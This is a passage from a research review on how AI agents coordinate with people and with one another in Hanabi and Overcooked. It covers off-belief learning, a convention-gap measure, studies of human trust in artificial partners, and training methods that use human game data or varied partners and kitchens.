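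Off-belief learning is no longer the best way to make separate runs compatible. Forkel and colleagues rebuilt it and trained agents up to level 6. Level-6 agents from separate runs scored 24.30 together, slightly less than agents from ordinary training with a large entropy bonus. One run to level 6 took more than 240 GPU hours, compared with more than 40 for ordinary training. In Yokai, the level-4 agents averaged 2.8 with separately trained partners, well below other-play. The method is still useful for measuring conventions, because it produces a series of agents that begins with grounded play and adds conventions step by step.

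### The convention gap

A drop in score when partners change is evidence that some convention existed, but it doesn't reveal which one or how much the players relied on it. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a more direct measure. Each time someone plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed:

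convention gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

N is the number of plays, p̂ᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i, and yᵢ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. The researchers report the gap in percentage points.

In their worked example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and that its number is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red pile stands at 1 and the blue pile at 3. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The other cards in the player's hand arrived after the hints, so they add no information. Counting the copies that remain gives eight equally likely possibilities:

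| Card | Copies unaccounted for | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | no |
| Red 4 | 1 | no |
| Red 5 | 1 | no |
| Blue 2 | 1 | no |
| Blue 3 | 0 | no |
| Blue 4 | 2 | yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | no |

Three of the eight would fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a player made eight plays like this and only one failed, the observed failure rate would be 12.5% and the gap would be 50 percentage points.

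Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap must average out to zero over many games under three conditions:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what they literally reveal.
3. The player acts only on the record of the game, with no information from outside it.

A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or number meets the second condition. The proof compares all the shuffles that fit the record of the game so far. A fair shuffle makes them equally likely at the start. Under the other two conditions, each would have led to the recorded choices with the same probability, so those choices don't make any shuffle more likely than another. The literal calculation also treats the shuffles as equally likely, so the failure probability it gives is correct, and lucky and unlucky plays cancel out in the long run.

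The researchers checked their program on about 2.06 million simulated plays that met all three conditions, and found a gap of −0.01 points. Even a partner who picks at random among all legal hints slightly violates the second condition, because a hint must point out at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand. Such partners produced gaps of 0.10 to 0.53 points.

### What a positive gap does not prove

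If the shuffle is fair and players have no outside information, a lasting gap means that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some way beyond their literal content. The two players may still not share a convention, and the player may not even have noticed the pattern. For example, a partner who prefers to hint playable cards makes the other player's plays safer than the literal calculation predicts. When the researchers paired simple rule-following receivers with partners of this kind, they measured gaps of 1.15 to 15.50 points.

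A larger gap also doesn't mean better play. An agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe never fails, and its gap is exactly zero. A gap near zero can also result from opposite errors that offset each other. In games with a level-5 partner, a level-1 agent's overall gap was 0.1 points, but it was −19.5 for cards that no hint had pointed to and +2.5 for cards that one hint had. Human games add another uncertainty because the logs don't show whether players learned something from chat or from how long a partner hesitated.

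### Five agent levels and human pairs

The gap grew with each level of off-belief learning and was larger still for human pairs. Fukushima and colleagues measured it over 1,000 games per agent level and 425 human games, and Fukushima and Puphal then compared the agents and humans situation by situation. The table includes a fifth level that the 2021 team released but did not report on.

| Players | Literal failure probability | Observed failure rate | Convention gap (points) |
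|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

The higher levels played cards that looked riskier, but their plays failed less often than level 1's. Level 1 has a small positive gap because it chooses useful hints, so its choice still depends on the hidden cards.

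Helpful hints don't fully explain the human figure. For each turn when someone played a card, Fukushima and colleagues also checked whether the card with the lowest literal failure probability would have failed. Those cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the cards people chose, so people were choosing well for reasons that the literal calculation leaves out. The gap was smaller, at 16.4 points, for people playing with artificial partners.

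Greater skill doesn't explain the larger human gap, since the human pairs averaged 18.52 points per game, fewer than level 5's 24.16. The human games come from hanab.live, the online platform used by the community that teaches its conventions, so the results may not apply to casual players. A second collection of 1,858 games showed a gap of 27.6 points and almost the same pattern across situations, but it came from the same platform and community.

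This bias is informative about strangers. Fukushima and Puphal separately examined pairs who had played only one recorded game together and whose members each appeared in at most two. The gap for these pairs was already 22.1 points (95% interval 17.8 to 26.0). Separately trained level-1 agents also cooperate well from their first game, with a gap of only 1.2 points. Strangers can therefore succeed either by assuming almost nothing about each other or by having learned the same conventions. The human gap was also much larger than level 5's in the first few turns (18.3 against 6.8 points), as expected if the players had learned a system beforehand.

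### One convention that people and agents share

About three-quarters of level 5's gap comes from playing a card straight after the partner has hinted its colour. A colour hint gives no direct information about the card's number, so these plays should fail 41.1% of the time. They failed 0.8% of the time, which suggests that by level 5 a colour hint mostly means "play this card". Level 5 made 40.4% of its plays this way, while level 1 made 18.1%, and its gap on those plays was only 1.0 point.

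The human community had the same convention, with a gap of 40.9 points in this situation, compared with 40.3 for level 5. In the situations that people and agents handle in similar ways, people were about as close to level 2 as to level 5. So with a few steps of reasoning from grounded play, agents that had never seen a human game reproduced a good part of what the community teaches. The convention could have been different, though, as it was for the other-play agents that hinted numbers.

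Level 5 also drew conclusions from hints several turns old. Its largest gaps, at 62.2 points, were for cards whose colour it had learned earlier and which it played after taking another action. Either the hint had kept its extra meaning, or the partner had added to that meaning by not warning against the card.

### Hints about a different card

People also use a kind of signal, called indirect reference, that did not emerge at any of the five levels. A player hints about one card to get the partner to play another. Suppose no pile has got past 1, so no 3 can be played yet, and a player hints "3" about a single card in the partner's hand. If the pair has agreed to give such a hint only for a card that will soon be playable, the partner can infer that they also hold the missing 2. The pair has also agreed which position to assume it is in, say the newest, so the partner plays their newest card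 although no hint has pointed to it. The Hanabi community calls this family of moves the finesse.

When people played a card straight after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for level 5. Such plays made up 2.64% of people's plays and 0.28% of level 5's. In the clearest cases, where no hint had ever touched the card people played, the literal failure probability was 69.6% and the observed failure rate was 5.7%. That estimate rests on 193 plays, but the second collection of games showed the same large difference between people and agents.

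Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may keep agents from learning the finesse, in which a player hints at one card to get another played. Each level interprets a hint as the level below would have meant it, starting from an agent whose hints carry only their literal content. If no lower level uses the finesse, a higher level has little basis for learning it. The researchers offer this as one interpretation and did not test it by changing the method. The limitation doesn't apply to all AI agents, since Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by language models use the finesse when the models receive a description of the community's conventions.

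### Blocking the conventions

A large gap shows where a pair departs from literal play, but not how much worse the pair would do without the convention. To measure that, Fukushima and Puphal blocked level-5 agents from playing cards in a chosen type of situation. Whenever an agent's preferred move was such a play, it had to take its next choice instead. All versions played the same 1,000 shuffled decks. Blocking any frequent move hurts performance somewhat, so for comparison they also blocked plays at random, equally often.

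Removing one convention at a time made little difference. The situation that contributed most to the gap covered 12.6% of plays, which were on average 57 percentage points safer than the literal content of the hints implied. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points per game, but random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. For another of the eight situations tested, blocking lowered the score less than random blocking did, so that convention had no detectable value.

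Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately add up to only 0.77. The agents have several ways to act on the same information, and blocking all eight at once leaves them fewer alternatives. When the program stopped them from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, they made many of those plays a turn later. The share of plays on cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap for those plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points. The score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, which the researchers attribute to the delay.

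A convention's contribution to the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a pair needs it. The researchers came closest to removing the colour signal altogether when they forbade agents from ever playing a card they knew only by its colour. This reduced the gap to 3.5 and lowered the pair's score by 5.77 points to about 18.3, below the 21.1 that level 1 scored in the same study with hardly any conventions. Unlike level 1, which had learned to play without the signal, the blocked agents had learned to depend on it and were not retrained. Retraining would probably recover some of the loss. The finesse can't be valued this way because the agents so rarely use it.

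### When the partner does not share the convention

A similar loss occurs without any interference when a level-5 agent meets a level-1 partner. Level 1 gives colour hints for their literal content, but level 5 often takes them as instructions to play. Level 5's failure rate on such plays rose from about 1% to 13.3%, and the pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the level-1 agent would have scored with a copy of itself.

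Agents at levels 2 to 5 played together much better. Across 25 combinations of separately trained agents, levels 2 and 5 averaged 22.8 points together, close to what level 2 scores with itself. The lower level's conventions seem to be roughly a subset of the higher level's, so the higher-level agent can still interpret most of its partner's moves. Designers who agree on off-belief learning may not need to agree on the exact level, as long as they all go beyond level 1.

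Taught conventions are a harder test for these agents. Chirra and colleagues paired them with the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community built to follow their basic conventions. Level-4 off-belief agents averaged 5.19 points with the bot, although they score 23.76 with agents from other runs of the same method. Going to level 6 raised the score only to 5.56. More reasoning from a random starting point does not lead to the particular conventions that a community has chosen.

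A written description of that system helped far more. When language models received the basic conventions as text and wrote programs to play by them, the programs averaged between 18.2 and 20.3 with the bot, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Without the text, the same models' programs averaged between 7.4 and 14.9. Even then, the models could recall most of the conventions when asked, but the text identified which system their partner would be using.

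These programs scored about 18 to 21 points when playing with their own kind, less than trained agents did. The researchers therefore trained a neural network in self-play and rewarded it for matching the moves of a program that followed the text. The best of these agents averaged almost 22 points with the bot. They averaged 24.3 with themselves, about as much as level 5 of off-belief learning, so learning a convention that strangers already shared barely lowered their self-play scores.

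## People playing Hanabi with artificial partners

A bot that follows human conventions can stand in for a person in a test, but unlike a person, it has no opinion of its partner. People may stop trying with a partner they can't understand. The 20-person trial of other-play recorded only scores, so it could not show whether people wanted to play with the agent.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 participants each play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows common human conventions. Participants did not know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order of the agents. Participants rated a list of statements after each game and compared the two agents directly at the end.

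Scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ detectably (p = 0.71), but participants preferred SmartBot. They favoured it on seven of the eight direct comparisons, including which agent they trusted more, understood better and considered the better Hanabi player. They were split only on which agent demanded more mental effort. Some found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

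Three participants scored much higher with the other-play agent than with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. Each reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the other-play agent. Over three games they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who rated themselves most experienced rated the other-play agent lower than the other ten did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that this knowledge doesn't help when a partner plays in an unfamiliar style.

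The study had 29 participants and did not use matched decks, so it could have missed a moderate difference in scores. It also did not establish that predictability was the reason for the preference. The researchers labelled two questions "predictability", but both asked whether the agent was reliable.

### Eight agents and 241 people

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) examined predictability directly in a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. They first had a large pool of agents play with one another and measured how each behaved. They then chose eight agents to play with people: a random player, SmartBot, a weaker rule-based program called HolmesBot, an other-play agent, an agent trained with Any-Play, a method that rewards varied play, and off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4.

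Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was for practice. They earned a dollar for every point of their average score. Many had never played Hanabi, but 93 rated their familiarity with it at 4 or more out of 7. After each set of games, participants rated eight statements, and the researchers added up the ratings for six of them to get a teamwork rating. One of the six was "The bot is predictable", and the others covered good teamwork, trust, whether each side understood the other's intentions, and whether the pair would do well in future.

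The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, although they were trained without human games. People also scored more with them than with the other-play and Any-Play agents. In tests with unrelated artificial agents, however, the other-play and Any-Play agents had done better, averaging 16.4 and 16.1 points, compared with between 12.5 and 14.8 for the three off-belief agents.

Participants in the larger study rated SmartBot and the other-play agent similarly. Siu and colleagues say this largely supports their earlier result, but participants in that 2021 study clearly preferred SmartBot. The mix of players may explain the difference. Most participants in 2021 were experienced, and the less experienced ones rated the two agents alike. The larger study included many beginners, but the researchers did not break down its ratings by experience.

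They did calculate how strongly each measure of an agent's behaviour correlated with the teamwork rating. The random player was an extreme case that distorted several of the results, so the figures here leave it out:

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with separately trained agents from the same method | 0.23 |
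| Score with unrelated agents | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions (entropy) | 0.30 |
| Independence of actions from context | −0.22 |
| How often it discards a card it knows would fit | −0.20 |
| How often it plays a card it knows would fit | 0.17 |

These correlations are weak. The variety of actions accounts for 9% of the variation in ratings, and the score with the human partner accounts for 4%, as calculated by squaring each correlation. Good results with unrelated agents, which researchers often treat as a sign that an agent will suit people, did not predict the ratings.

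The evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. Apart from the score with the human partner, each measure has a single average value per agent, so every correlation is based on at most seven agents. The three off-belief agents among the seven have the three highest entropies, so the correlation with variety may show only that people liked off-belief agents, for whatever reason.

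### Varied actions that a partner can expect

The entropy in this study measures how evenly an agent spreads its moves across the possible actions over whole games, regardless of when it makes them. A preference for varied actions therefore need not contradict the idea that people like predictable partners. An agent's entropy is H(A) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), where p(a) is the share of its moves that are action a. Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions, so the maximum is ln 20, or about 3.0. The seven agents' entropies ranged from 2.56 to 2.82.

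A partner also sees the situation in which the agent acts. Write C for that situation. The entropy then splits into two parts:

H(A) = H(A | C) + I(A; C)

H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the situation is known, and I(A; C) is the amount that the situation reveals about the action. Suppose a simple game has four equally common situations and four possible actions:

| Agent | Overall entropy | Entropy once the situation is known |
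|---|---|---|
| Always discards its oldest card | 0 | 0 |
| Picks an action at random | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Has a different fixed action for each situation | 1.39 | 0 |

The agent with a fixed action for each situation varies its actions as much overall as the random agent, but a partner who understands its rule can predict every move. The agent that always discards is equally predictable but useless in Hanabi. To predict an agent's moves, the partner must also be able to see what they depend on. A passer-by could not see the clock that the corridor robot's actions depended on.

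Siu and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They measured context independence, which is high when each action goes with one kind of situation regardless of what else is happening. People gave higher ratings to agents that scored low on this measure, but the scores hardly differed. Six of the seven agents scored between 0.103 and 0.107, and HolmesBot scored 0.118. The researchers add that people might well want a repetitive partner in other work, such as manufacturing.

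### Mistakes that anyone can see

Some moves are bad whatever the partner does. It is a blunder to discard a card that the hints have shown can be played successfully, since playing it would gain a point, and playing a card that the hints have shown does not fit loses a life. Because both players have seen the same hints, a person can be most confident about the agent's next move in these situations.

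Siu and colleagues gave participants a button to press whenever the agent's last move seemed questionable, without defining the word, to find out which moves bothered people. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the agent had known that the card would not fit. In 13% of the presses that followed a discard, the agent had known that the card would fit. In games between artificial agents, each kind of blunder made up at most about 1% of moves.

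The researchers estimate that when an agent discards known playable cards one percentage point more often, its teamwork rating tends to be 9 points lower, about a quarter of the scale. None of the seven agents made this mistake on more than about 0.5% of its turns, so this estimate extrapolates beyond the data. Over the observed range, the same slope gives a drop of four or five points. For plays of cards known not to fit, the correlation was close to zero, but it fell to −0.16 when the researchers also removed HolmesBot, whose games often ended before it knew enough about its cards to make this mistake.

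A move that looks like a blunder may turn out to be useful later. Siu and colleagues compare such moves to one in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which commentators first took for a mistake and later saw as decisive. In a cooperative game, the partner may lose trust in the agent before the move proves useful. The researchers suggest training agents to avoid such moves, or explaining the moves to people beforehand.

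### Ratings of predictability alone

The larger Siu study, including its appendices, reports predictability only as part of summed ratings. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) reports predictability ratings separately. In that study, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, whose rules came from human play, and two with a learned agent that had trained by playing with Piers. After each pair of games, the students rated their partner from 1 to 6 on several statements, including that it was predictable how the partner would react in different situations.

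| Statement | Human partner | Piers | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Able to detect difficulties on the way to the goal | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Average over the questionnaire | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Piers seemed as predictable as another person, but the students rated people slightly higher overall. One of the largest differences was in noticing difficulties, which requires a partner to respond when the plan goes wrong. After the games but before the questionnaire, the researchers told the students whether each partner had been a person or a program. This may have affected the comparison between people and Piers, but it can't explain the large difference between the two programs.

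Students who found a partner more predictable also tended to rate it higher on the other statements. The correlation was 0.71 for Piers, 0.64 for human partners and 0.45 for the learned agent. This is the most direct evidence that people prefer partners they can predict, but it doesn't establish whether predictability caused the higher ratings. Someone who has just enjoyed a successful game may rate everything highly. The learned agent was probably also a weaker player, since agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with others.

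All three studies relied on participants' impressions of how predictable or reliable an agent was. None asked participants to guess an agent's next move and checked whether they were right.

### Hints chosen for their effect

Records of what people did with an agent's hints are a better test of whether they understood it. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 games that 228 people had played with three agents built by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba for *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (2017). The program picked one of the three at random for each game:

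- Outer hints about a playable card if it sees one, naming the colour or number at random from whatever it has not yet told the person about that card.
- Intentional works out what it wants the person to do with each card, predicts how they would react to each possible hint, and rejects hints likely to cause the wrong play or discard.
- Full chooses its hints in the same way and also treats the person's hints as instructions to play or discard.

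Suppose a person holds a red 2 that fits and a red 4 that does not. Outer may hint "red", which points to both cards. Intentional would predict that the person might then play the 4, so it would hint "2" instead if that singled out the red 2.

People took similar risks with all three agents, judging by the literal content of the hints, but the results were very different:

| Agent | Literal failure probability | Observed failure rate | Failure rate straight after the agent's hint |
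|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 30.8% |

Outer's hints gave people slightly more information than those of Full and Intentional, ruling out 39% of the remaining possibilities across the whole hand compared with 36 to 37%. But only 43.5% of the cards Outer pointed to were playable, compared with 57 to 59% for the other two agents. People who treated a hint as a suggestion to play were therefore right much more often with Full and Intentional. Both agents chose hints by predicting the person's reaction, and this helped people even though nobody had agreed on a convention beforehand.

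Two enthusiasts made 53% of all the human plays, but leaving them out hardly changes the comparison. The difference also doesn't come from different people playing with different agents, because the convention gap was larger with Full for all 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer.

Average scores ranged from 2.9 with Outer to 12.1 with Intentional, counting games that ended on the third lost life as zero. People's own plays failed least often with Full, but Full did not have the highest average. This may be because it treated people's hints as instructions and took risks on its own cards, and 15.4% of its plays failed. Intentional almost never played a card unless the card was certain to be safe.

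People playing with the three artificial partners also failed often when they played cards that no hint had pointed to. These plays failed 84.3% of the time, compared with the 72.2% failure rate implied by the literal content of the hints. Among human pairs on hanab.live, they failed 22.3% of the time, compared with an implied 68.5%. The two sets of players came from different platforms, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that human partners supported these plays in ways the agents didn't.

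### Training agents on human games

Agents could learn human habits by playing with people, but training takes millions of games. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) notes that AI agents rarely have that much access to human players. Researchers have therefore used records of human games instead.

The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the move a person made in each recorded situation. A clone often plays badly in situations the records don't cover, and one mistake can lead it into more of them. Further training through self-play makes it stronger but can produce private codes. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by penalising the agent for moving too far from human play. Siu and colleagues note that these agents had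 some of the best reported results with people. They couldn't include them in their own comparison because Hu and Wu's team had bought its human data and did not release the agents.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used the same idea to build human proxies against which anyone can test an agent. They started from 101,096 two-player games on hanab.live, all played with the conventions that its community teaches, known as the H-Group conventions. They trained clones on these games and then improved them in self-play by minimising

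(1 − λ) × (self-play loss) + λ × (divergence from the clone)

The first term falls as the agent learns to score more, and the second rises as its choices depart from the clone's. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The two clones for two-player games scored zero in 11% and 18% of games played with copies of themselves. After the extra training, they scored zero in at most 0.1% of games, and their average scores rose by 3 and 4 points, to 22.6 and 23.0.

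The finished proxies still behaved much like the people in the records. They gave hints about as often, and their first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points below the clones' rate. The human move was among their top four choices 95% of the time. So a good model of this community can often predict a member's exact next move and nearly always narrow the options to a few.

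Teams that enter the challenge get only 1,858 of the two-player games to learn from, and their agents then play 1,000 games with the proxies. An optional second test measures how much probability an agent gives to the moves that people actually made. The researchers tested several existing methods as baselines:

| Agent | Uses human games | Average score with the proxies | Error in predicting human moves |
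|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | no | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | yes | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | no | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | no | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved in self-play with a penalty | yes | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary self-play | no | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone alone | yes | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a varied population of self-play partners.

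Agents that predicted human moves well did not necessarily play well with people. The clone alone predicted human moves best but had the lowest score. The best response had the second-highest score, although it predicted human moves badly because it had learned to complement human play rather than copy it. More data would help, since a best response to a clone trained on all the games averaged 22.59. With only the small sample, no method that used human games matched off-belief learning, which did not use any.

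Average scores don't show how uneven some of these partnerships were. The other-play agent's median score was 19, but its average was only 13.91 because some games went very badly.

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model that has since been superseded, in 100 games. It averaged 5.43 points when given only the state of the game and 9.91 when the prompt also described the H-Group conventions. Its median score was zero in both cases. In three-player games, the description made almost no difference (14.38 without it and 14.62 with it).

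Designers can also build human conventions into agents, as Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman did in *Augmenting the Action Space with Conventions to Improve Multi-Agent Cooperation in Hanabi* (2025). According to Fukushima and colleagues, the method adds human-style conventions to the actions an agent can choose from. The agent can then select a convention directly, which matters for moves like the finesse that off-belief training did not produce.

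### Players outside the community

An agent that has learned H-Group conventions should work well with H-Group players, but a beginner won't know what its hints mean. The challenge can't measure this problem, because all its proxies come from games that followed those conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the conventions are a collection of techniques that players mix according to their skill, so the games still vary in style. They leave testing the proxies with real people to future work.

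An agent's score depends on which stand-in for the community it plays with. Level-4 off-belief agents averaged 21.04 with these proxies but only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot. The proxies use the whole history of the game, and Dizdarević and colleagues expect them to adjust when a partner's moves show a different convention. A bot with fixed rules may keep misreading the same kind of hint. People probably adjust too, since participants in the 2021 study scored more with whichever agent they played second. If so, scores with the bot exaggerate how many points agents lose with people by not sharing their convention. Scores with the proxies may understate that loss, because self-play training made the proxies more robust than the human records alone would have.

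The human trials give some indirect evidence about outsiders. SmartBot follows common human conventions, and in 2021 experienced players showed the clearest preference for it over the other-play agent. In the larger study, which included many beginners, SmartBot had no such advantage, and off-belief agents that had never seen a human convention were among the best liked. These results fit the idea that a taught convention mainly helps people who have learned it, although the agents also differed in many other ways.

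Records of successful games are also a poor guide to what happens when conventions aren't shared. The 1,858 released two-player games had an average score of 23.4 and a minimum of 13. Human pairs in Fukushima and colleagues' sample from the same platform averaged 18.5, counting lost games as zero. If the released games are typical of the full collection, the proxies learned mostly from partnerships that worked. Siu and colleagues similarly argue that the records used to train any agent on human games probably don't capture how people change their play, or stop making an effort, once they lose trust in an artificial partner.

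## Overcooked agents trained with varied partners and kitchens

An agent that has learned one community's conventions has an advantage only with people who share them. The rival approach is to train an agent with so many ways of playing that no single convention works and it has to respond to what its partner does. Researchers have developed this idea mainly in Overcooked, a game where two cooks move around a small kitchen at the same time.

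### The game and its five kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid, and both can see all of it. At each time step, a cook moves one square, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to the serving point. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and they make as many deliveries as they can in a fixed time, such as 400 steps.

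| Kitchen | Layout | What the cooks have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room | How to avoid bumping into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Separate halves, each better placed for different jobs | Who should do which job |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Which way round to walk |
| Forced Coordination | A divider, with onions and dishes on one side and pots and serving point on the other | How to pass everything across |
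| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central counter | Whether to carry onions round or pass them over |

The ring is similar to the corridor problem. Two cooks stay out of each other's way if they walk in the same direction, whether clockwise or counterclockwise, but meet face to face if they walk in opposite directions.

### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play agents would do badly with people, and tested an alternative that uses human games:

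1. Record about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the records in half.
2. Train a behavioural clone on each half. One clone serves as a training partner and the other as a human proxy for testing.
3. Start training the agent in self-play, then gradually replace its copy with the first clone, so that the agent learns a best response to it.

Self-play agents and agents from a population that had trained together scored highly with themselves but much lower with the proxy. The agent trained with the clone did much better with the proxy. Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher overall than both alternatives. It led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better alternative in the other two.

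The researchers' observations suggest why. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In the ring, agents of both older types usually expected traffic to go one way during a given part of the task, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent stuck to the shorter path when fetching soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

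People also learned to work around rigid agents. In Cramped Room, the older agents always carried soup along the same path, even when someone was standing in it, so people kept clear. These agents were predictable, but people had to do all the adapting. Carroll and colleagues think this adaptation is why the clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, which couldn't learn.

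They also considered that a clone's erratic behavior might explain their results by taking the agent into a wider range of situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent trained in many different kitchens. Later studies took up both ideas.

### Partners with different habits and skills

In 2021, Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human records with a population of artificial partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, has three steps:

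1. Train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting points, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from novices to experts.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent to earn the highest average score with partners drawn at random.

The frozen partners can't learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. If some partners walk clockwise and others counterclockwise, an agent that always goes one way will keep running into those going the other way. It does better by watching its partner and following. A person can't learn such an agent's route in advance, but can still predict that it will fit in with whatever they do. Training with a varied population doesn't guarantee this, though. One agent trained this way still kept to a fixed route around the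 ring.

Strouse and colleagues tested what the novices contributed by training another agent with the 32 experts alone. The table shows average deliveries per game of 540 steps:

| Test partner | Trained with all skill levels | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The 32 experts alone provided chances to learn different conventions, so much of the benefit came from variety in skill. Adding partners with different network designs did not improve results further.

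In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every method. Pairs of a person and a fictitious co-play agent scored highest overall, and people preferred these agents to all the others. Fictitious co-play agents also moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests fewer standoffs. In kitchens with two pots, they used both almost equally, with 55.5% of use going to the pot they used more. People split their use about as evenly, while the other agents relied heavily on one pot.

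The trial included agents trained with a human clone, but only five human games were recorded per kitchen, and each clone learned from half of them. More human data might have changed the result. In the Hanabi challenge, an agent trained as a best response to a clone scored higher with the human proxies than one trained by fictitious co-play.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

A fictitious co-play agent learns to play only in the kitchen it trained in. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) returned to self-play but changed the kitchen from game to game. They first tried the idea on a small grid where two agents earn points by standing on different goal squares. In a fixed layout, one agent can learn to go up while its copy goes down, but this fails with a new partner that also goes up. When the goals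 and starting positions keep changing, no fixed direction works, so the agent has to respond to where the goals and its partner are.

Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with separately trained partners in a layout they had never seen, where a perfect player would score 0.955. The researchers then added a second pair of goals, so that the agents also had to agree on which pair to use. The score fell to 0.404, though fictitious co-play scored lower, at 0.251. Changing layouts therefore helped less when there were more ways to coordinate.

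Jha and colleagues trained Overcooked agents in kitchens generated by a program. The program takes the walls of a standard kitchen, moves the pots, ingredients, dishes and serving points, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Jha and colleagues excluded the five standard kitchens from training, but their agents still had higher average cross-play scores in those kitchens than agents trained specifically for each one. The specialised agents scored nothing in 100 new kitchens.

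The human trial had 80 participants, half in the ring and half in Counter Circuit. Cross-environment agents scored higher with people than fictitious co-play agents did, but lower than agents trained with E3T, a method in which the training partner sometimes acts at random. Participants still rated the cross-environment agents the most adaptive, consistent and enjoyable to play with, and the least frustrating. An agent can therefore seem consistent while adapting to its partner.

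These agents also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that they learned a general norm of keeping out of the way, since blocking a partner hurts performance in almost any kitchen. This habit helps even when the partner doesn't know about it, unlike a convention about direction. It could still cause trouble when two agents both give way, as it did for the two driverless taxis.

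The evidence for a norm is only suggestive, because the researchers counted collisions without adjusting for how much work the pair did, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to collide. They also noticed that their agents sometimes scored fewer points because they moved aside or went along with a person's poor strategy. In such cases, a better teammate might lead the person to a better convention.

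### Varying partners and kitchens together

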